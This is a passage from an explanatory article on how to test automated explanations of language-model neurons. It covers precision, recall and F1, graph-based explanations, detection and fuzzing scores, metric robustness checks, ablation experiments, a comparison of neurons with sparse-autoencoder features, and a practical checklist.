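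A more direct test is to take all the tokens in a narrow activation band and count how many fit the explanation. If 95 per cent of the tokens with activations between 2.9 and 3.1 are days, "days of the week" is a good description of that band. If only half are, the explanation fails to cover half the tokens in the band, even if its correlation over the whole text is high.

### Precision and recall

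An explanation can be wrong by covering texts that don't activate the neuron or by leaving out texts that do. Precision is the share of covered texts that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating texts that the explanation covers.

Suppose 40 texts in a test set mention a day of the week, and 32 of them activate the neuron. Another 32 texts activate it because they mention metals. The explanation "days of the week" then has a precision of 32/40 = 0.80 and a recall of 32/64 = 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

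F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 0.62

An explanation that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts should have high precision but low recall. High recall with low precision suggests that the explanation is too broad. For example, if a neuron responds only to "Monday", the explanation "days of the week" would have perfect recall but low precision.

Huang and colleagues used these measures on 300 of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8. To test whether each neuron activated when it should, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. They checked these sentences by hand and found that over 95 per cent were valid. They also searched a large collection of texts for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the explanation.

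The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 score 0.56. Explanations assigned to random neurons had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's explanations contained some information about their neurons. But they were often wrong, even though they were among the best 0.6 per cent by OpenAI's score. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

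The recall of 0.50 is partly due to a strict standard. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, so missing even a very weak activation lowered an explanation's recall. This standard is fair if the explanation is supposed to describe everything that activates the neuron, but OpenAI claimed only that explanations scoring 0.8 account for most of a neuron's behaviour at its highest activations.

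The precision of 0.64 is harder to excuse, and OpenAI's score is unlikely to detect this kind of error. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of five random texts contains it. The explanation could therefore easily get a perfect score even though one of the two years it names doesn't activate the neuron.

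Across the 300 explanations, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score. This suggests that choosing the explanations with the very highest OpenAI scores wouldn't help much. The two measures could still be related over a wider range, because all 300 explanations had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1.

Some explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of those in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Others have the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the explanation is wrong if a question mark doesn't activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may be a better medium for explanations.

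### Graphs instead of sentences

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, took a step in this direction. They turned each neuron's strongest texts into a graph of the tokens and contexts that activate it:

1. Find the token with the highest activation in each text, and keep the shortest stretch before it that preserves at least half of that activation.
2. Replace each remaining token with a blank in turn, to see which ones the activation depends on.
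3. Replace the important tokens with plausible alternatives from another language model, and keep the new texts that still activate the neuron strongly.
4. Combine the results into a graph. Each path through it is a sequence of tokens that ends in an activating token, with the activation stored at the end.

A graph like this can record that "Monday" and "copper" have the same activation without needing a word that describes both. The researchers found that polysemantic neurons often have graphs with separate parts. One neuron's graph had three parts, one each for a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase.

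They built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. They built each graph from ten of the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly and tested it on the other ten. In the test, they counted a token as active if its activation was above half of the neuron's maximum. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables, one storing the tokens that activated the neuron and the other storing each of these tokens together with the tokens before it.

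| Method | Precision, layer 0 | Recall, layer 0 | F1, layer 0 | Precision, layer 5 | Recall, layer 5 | F1, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Tokens only | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Tokens with exact context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The token table has high recall but low precision, because a token that activates the neuron in one context may not in another. Even in the first layer, more than half of its predicted activations were wrong. The graphs do better because they include the relevant context, but they too become much less accurate in deeper layers.

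The conditions were also favourable. The test texts came from the top of each neuron's activation range, so the results don't cover weaker activations. The model used an activation function that makes neurons less polysemantic than those in GPT-2 XL.

Researchers can search the graphs for unusual neurons. Foote and colleagues found one that activates on many different, unrelated tokens whenever they are part of a repeated sequence, such as the second "b" in "a b … a b". Tokens with equal activation on this neuron would have repetition in common even though their meanings were unrelated.

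### Detection and fuzzing

Simulating an activation for every token is expensive. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The pipeline's paper, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced five new ways to score explanations. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, turn scoring into yes-or-no questions.

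In detection, a language model is given the explanation and a text, and predicts whether the text should activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are highlighted, and the model predicts whether those tokens should activate the unit. According to Neuronpedia's description of the fuzzing score, the activating texts come from different parts of the activation range. The other texts have the same proportion of tokens highlighted, but at random.

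Fuzzing can therefore reveal an explanation that identifies the right texts but the wrong tokens within them. If a neuron responds to commas in football reports, the explanation "football" could score well on detection but should score poorly on fuzzing. Both methods can use weak activations as well as strong ones, so researchers can report accuracy separately for each activation band and see at which levels an explanation fails.

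Accuracy can be high even when an explanation misses much of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to days and metals, and a judge uses the explanation "days of the week" to classify ten texts that activate the neuron and ten that don't. The judge recognizes the five activating texts about days, misses the five about metals and correctly rejects the other ten. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, although the explanation covers only half of the neuron's behaviour.

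An explanation can be too broad and still score highly. Suppose a neuron responds only to "Monday", and the test uses equal numbers of texts that activate it and texts that don't. If 2 per cent of the inactive texts mention another day, the explanation "days of the week" is right for every active text and 98 per cent of inactive ones, an accuracy of 99 per cent. Exposing the error would require many inactive texts that mention other days, such as Tuesday or Friday.

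The test data may also contain clues that have nothing to do with the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about such structural shortcuts. For example, if active texts had more highlighted tokens than inactive ones, a judge could do well by counting them. A simple check would be to give the judge another neuron's explanation with the same texts. If accuracy stayed well above 50 per cent, something other than the explanation would be responsible.

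### Descriptions for Llama 3.1

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce published a similar dataset for a newer model, with descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a cost of about five cents per neuron. These gated neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so the researchers described both ends of the range. On one neuron, the strongest activations at one end came from texts about the American West Coast, and many of those at the other end came from texts about the East Coast.

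One method improved on OpenAI's mainly by generating more descriptions. A language model wrote 25 descriptions for each end of a neuron's activation range, and a simulator trained for the purpose selected the best one. The descriptions varied widely in quality. For example, one neuron responds to fragments containing the letters "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB". A description that listed such fragments scored 0.86, while one about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01. The tokens that activate this neuron most strongly have similar spellings but unrelated meanings.

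The automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61 on 100 random neurons, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could revise each description after seeing its score. The averages were 0.38 and 0.34 with a simulator that had no special training. By this measure, the automatic descriptions were at least as good as the expert's, but both simulators are language models and may work better with descriptions that people find less clear.

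These scores can't be compared directly with the average of 0.15 for GPT-2 XL because the models, the texts and the mix of texts used for scoring are different. OpenAI's mixed test used five texts with high activations and five random ones, whereas Choi and colleagues used 20 with high activations and five random ones. They acknowledge that their descriptions may not represent weaker activations, and that some of the neurons most important for a particular output had activations below the range they described. They also found that some neurons described as being about the Bible were active on texts with no biblical content.

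### Metrics that miss a spoiled explanation

There are many ways to score an explanation, so the scores themselves are worth testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, starts with a hypothetical neuron that activates on pets. Out of six images, it activates on the two of dogs and the one of a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do either.

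| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". IoU is highest for the correct explanation.

The researchers turned this into two tests. They took the correct labels for a neuron's concept and either removed half of them at random or added as many wrong ones. Removing labels makes the explanation too narrow and adding wrong ones makes it too broad, so a good metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table lists how often the score fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several vision and language models.

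| Metric | Score falls after removing labels | Score falls after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: F1, IoU, correlation on random inputs, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. The metrics that failed include correlation on a mixture of strong and random inputs, which is the kind of score OpenAI and Transluce used, and balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive ones. Detection measures the same thing as balanced accuracy when it uses equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so it probably has the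 same weakness.

Most of these failures happen because neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron activates on 25 texts out of 25,000, and the explanation covers exactly those. If the explanation also covered 25 texts that don't activate the neuron, precision would fall from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67, but accuracy would fall only to 0.999. If we computed the score on just the 25 active texts and 25 random ones, the sample would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including any of the wrong texts, so the score would usually stay the same.

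A label can be incomplete when a neuron activates equally on unrelated tokens. For example, if a neuron responds equally to days and metals, the label "days of the week" covers about half of what it should. Scores based only on texts that a language model writes to fit the explanation tend to miss this. The texts will all be about days and will all activate the neuron, so the explanation will seem perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues found that such scores favour explanations that are too narrow.

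Another test of the metrics used neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Correlation on random inputs was the best at scoring correct explanations above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for correlation on the mixture.

However, a random sample must be large if the neuron is rarely active. A smaller sample could suffice if it deliberately included more texts that activate the neuron and more that fit the explanation. It would then contain enough of both kinds of error, and weighting each text by how common its type is in ordinary text would avoid exaggerating how often those errors occur.

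### One explanation or several

If unrelated tokens share an activation on a neuron, it is natural to write several explanations for that neuron. *NeuronScope* uses language models to propose broad explanations, break them into simpler parts, and group the parts into separate meanings. It then revises each meaning's explanation based on how well that explanation predicts activations.

Adding explanations can raise a score artificially, as can using longer formulas for activation ranges. It therefore makes sense to check the precision of each explanation and the recall of the whole list, and to add an explanation only if it improves predictions on new texts. For the neuron that responds equally to days and metals, adding "metals" to the explanation "days" would raise recall from 0.5 to 1, while adding "sports" would only lower precision.

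### Changing a neuron's activation

All of these tests check what activates a neuron, but they can't establish what the model uses it for. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences.

A neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector of output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. If "Monday" and "copper" both have an activation of 3.0, the neuron adds the same vector for both, despite their different meanings. Later layers may still distinguish days from metals, but only by using information that didn't come from this neuron.

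The simplest causal test is ablation, in which researchers set the activation to zero or to its average and see how the model's predictions change. OpenAI also developed an ablation score for explanations, which replaces the neuron's activations with the ones the simulator predicts. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the score is

1 − (change caused by predicted activations) / (change caused by average activation)

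Here "change" means how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. If the predicted activations cause a change of 0.002 and the average activation causes a change of 0.010, the score is 0.8. An explanation that is no better than the average scores zero. OpenAI found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute for this score, and mostly used the correlation because it took less computation.

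Huang and colleagues used a more specific test. They gave the model "The year after 2023 is" but replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran similar tests on neurons that GPT-4 had described as responding to numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. These four categories make up 27 per cent of the explanations. In one test, the model had to complete "The capital of Canada is", and in another it had to put a verb into the past tense.

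Changing neurons chosen by their explanations had about the same effect as changing random neurons, except that neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. When Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons by how well their actual activations matched the concept, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the best 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. Some neurons clearly mattered for these tasks, so the explanations were probably a poor guide to which ones.

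They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. Individual neurons may still be useful, because other neurons may do the same work. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs in their small model. If one neuron in such a pair is ablated, the other may be enough to preserve the answer. A failed intervention is therefore only weak evidence against a description of what activates a neuron, but better evidence against the claim that the model depends on that neuron for the task.

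Even when an intervention has the predicted effect, the explanation may be wrong. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a paper on image models, points out that ablation identifies the neurons a model relies on but can't confirm that their descriptions are right. Suppose ablating the neuron for days and metals makes a model worse at questions about weekdays. A researcher who tests only those questions may conclude that "days of the week" is correct, even though the model has also become worse at questions about metals. The test should therefore include tasks that the ablation would not affect if the explanation were right.

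When researchers test an interpretation by replacing a neuron's activation, the new value should come from a real text, because a value that the neuron never reaches in ordinary text can produce effects that never normally occur. The new value should also differ from the old one. Exchanging the activations of "Monday" and "copper" would change nothing, because both are 3.0, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the neuron has no effect. Interventions on a single activation range can't separate the two tokens either, because both activations fall within the same range.

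### Neurons or sparse-autoencoder features

Since neurons often mix unrelated meanings, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* argues for explaining sparse-autoencoder features instead.

OpenAI researchers looked for directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and adjusted them to raise the explanation score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. Some of this difference is due to the adjustment.

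Recent results confirm that ordinary neurons are hard to describe. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons in each of several models, then tried to distinguish ten texts that activated each neuron from ten that did not. Its accuracy was between 57 and 67 per cent for three ordinary transformers and 87 per cent for one designed to be sparse, where guessing would give 50 per cent. If GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes on the inactive texts, 67 per cent would mean that it recognized only a third of the active ones.

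A high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to only one kind of text, though. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into smaller units and gives examples from a small Gemma model. One neuron with a score of 0.64 responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another with a score of 0.93 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The smaller units responded to more specific patterns, such as sports scores and cell biology.

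*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports hidden polysemanticity among sparse-autoencoder features too, along with redundancy. A feature's activation is a single number, like a neuron's, so we can also ask whether texts with equal activation on a feature are similar. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that some transcoder features closely match individual neurons, which suggests that features and neurons are not always very different.

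Neurons seem more useful for explaining a model's behaviour when researchers choose them by their effect on its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parent is" and "The parents are". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, kept the most important ones and set all the others to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's behaviour almost completely, and circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features had to be about the same size to do this.

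Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than sparse autoencoders, partly because researchers had measured the output of the whole feed-forward layer. Measuring the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution removed the remaining difference. Neurons also have the advantage of being exact parts of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations and leaves an error that may be hard to interpret.

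Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that represented particular steps, such as the state, and could change the model's answer by changing them. Huang and colleagues did not find a single neuron that does so, but the results are compatible because the successful interventions involved groups of neurons.

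As of October 2026, the best unit to study seems to depend on the purpose. Sparse-autoencoder features are generally easier to describe than neurons, especially across a wide range of activations. Neurons are competitive for tracing which parts of a model produce an answer, and they require no extra training. But a neuron can be essential to a task and still have no simple description. For example, 200 neurons may together control verb agreement without each one responding only to singular or plural nouns.

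### A checklist

Someone who wants to test an explanation of a neuron could proceed as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a rule that can fail. State which tokens and contexts should activate the neuron, which similar ones should not, and which activation range the rule covers. "Days of the week, with or without a capital letter, above 2.0" is testable. "Words related to time" hardly is.

2. Set aside texts for testing before writing the explanation. After every revision, use new texts for the final test.

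3. Measure precision with texts chosen because they fit the explanation, whatever their activation. Include rare examples as well as common ones, since a neuron may respond to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

4. Measure recall with texts chosen because they activate the neuron, whether or not they fit the explanation. Report the result separately for each activation band.

5. Look for tokens that have the same activation as a well-explained token but don't fit the explanation. If there are many, add a second explanation or look for a property that both kinds share, such as spelling, grammar or context.

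6. Compare the explanation with simple alternatives. These should include an explanation taken from another neuron and a table of each token's average activation. If the table predicts just as well, the explanation may be a useful summary, but it has not captured anything about context.

7. Spoil the explanation on purpose. Remove half of what it covers, then restore that and add unrelated texts. If the score hardly changes in either case, use a different metric.

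8. Before changing the neuron's activation, write down which predictions should change, in which direction, and which should stay the same. Use values that occur in real texts, and compare the result with changes of the same size to other neurons in the layer.

9. If one neuron has no effect, repeat the test with a group of neurons that respond to the same texts. An effect that appears only for the group suggests that the model spreads the work across several neurons, and the claim should then be about the group.
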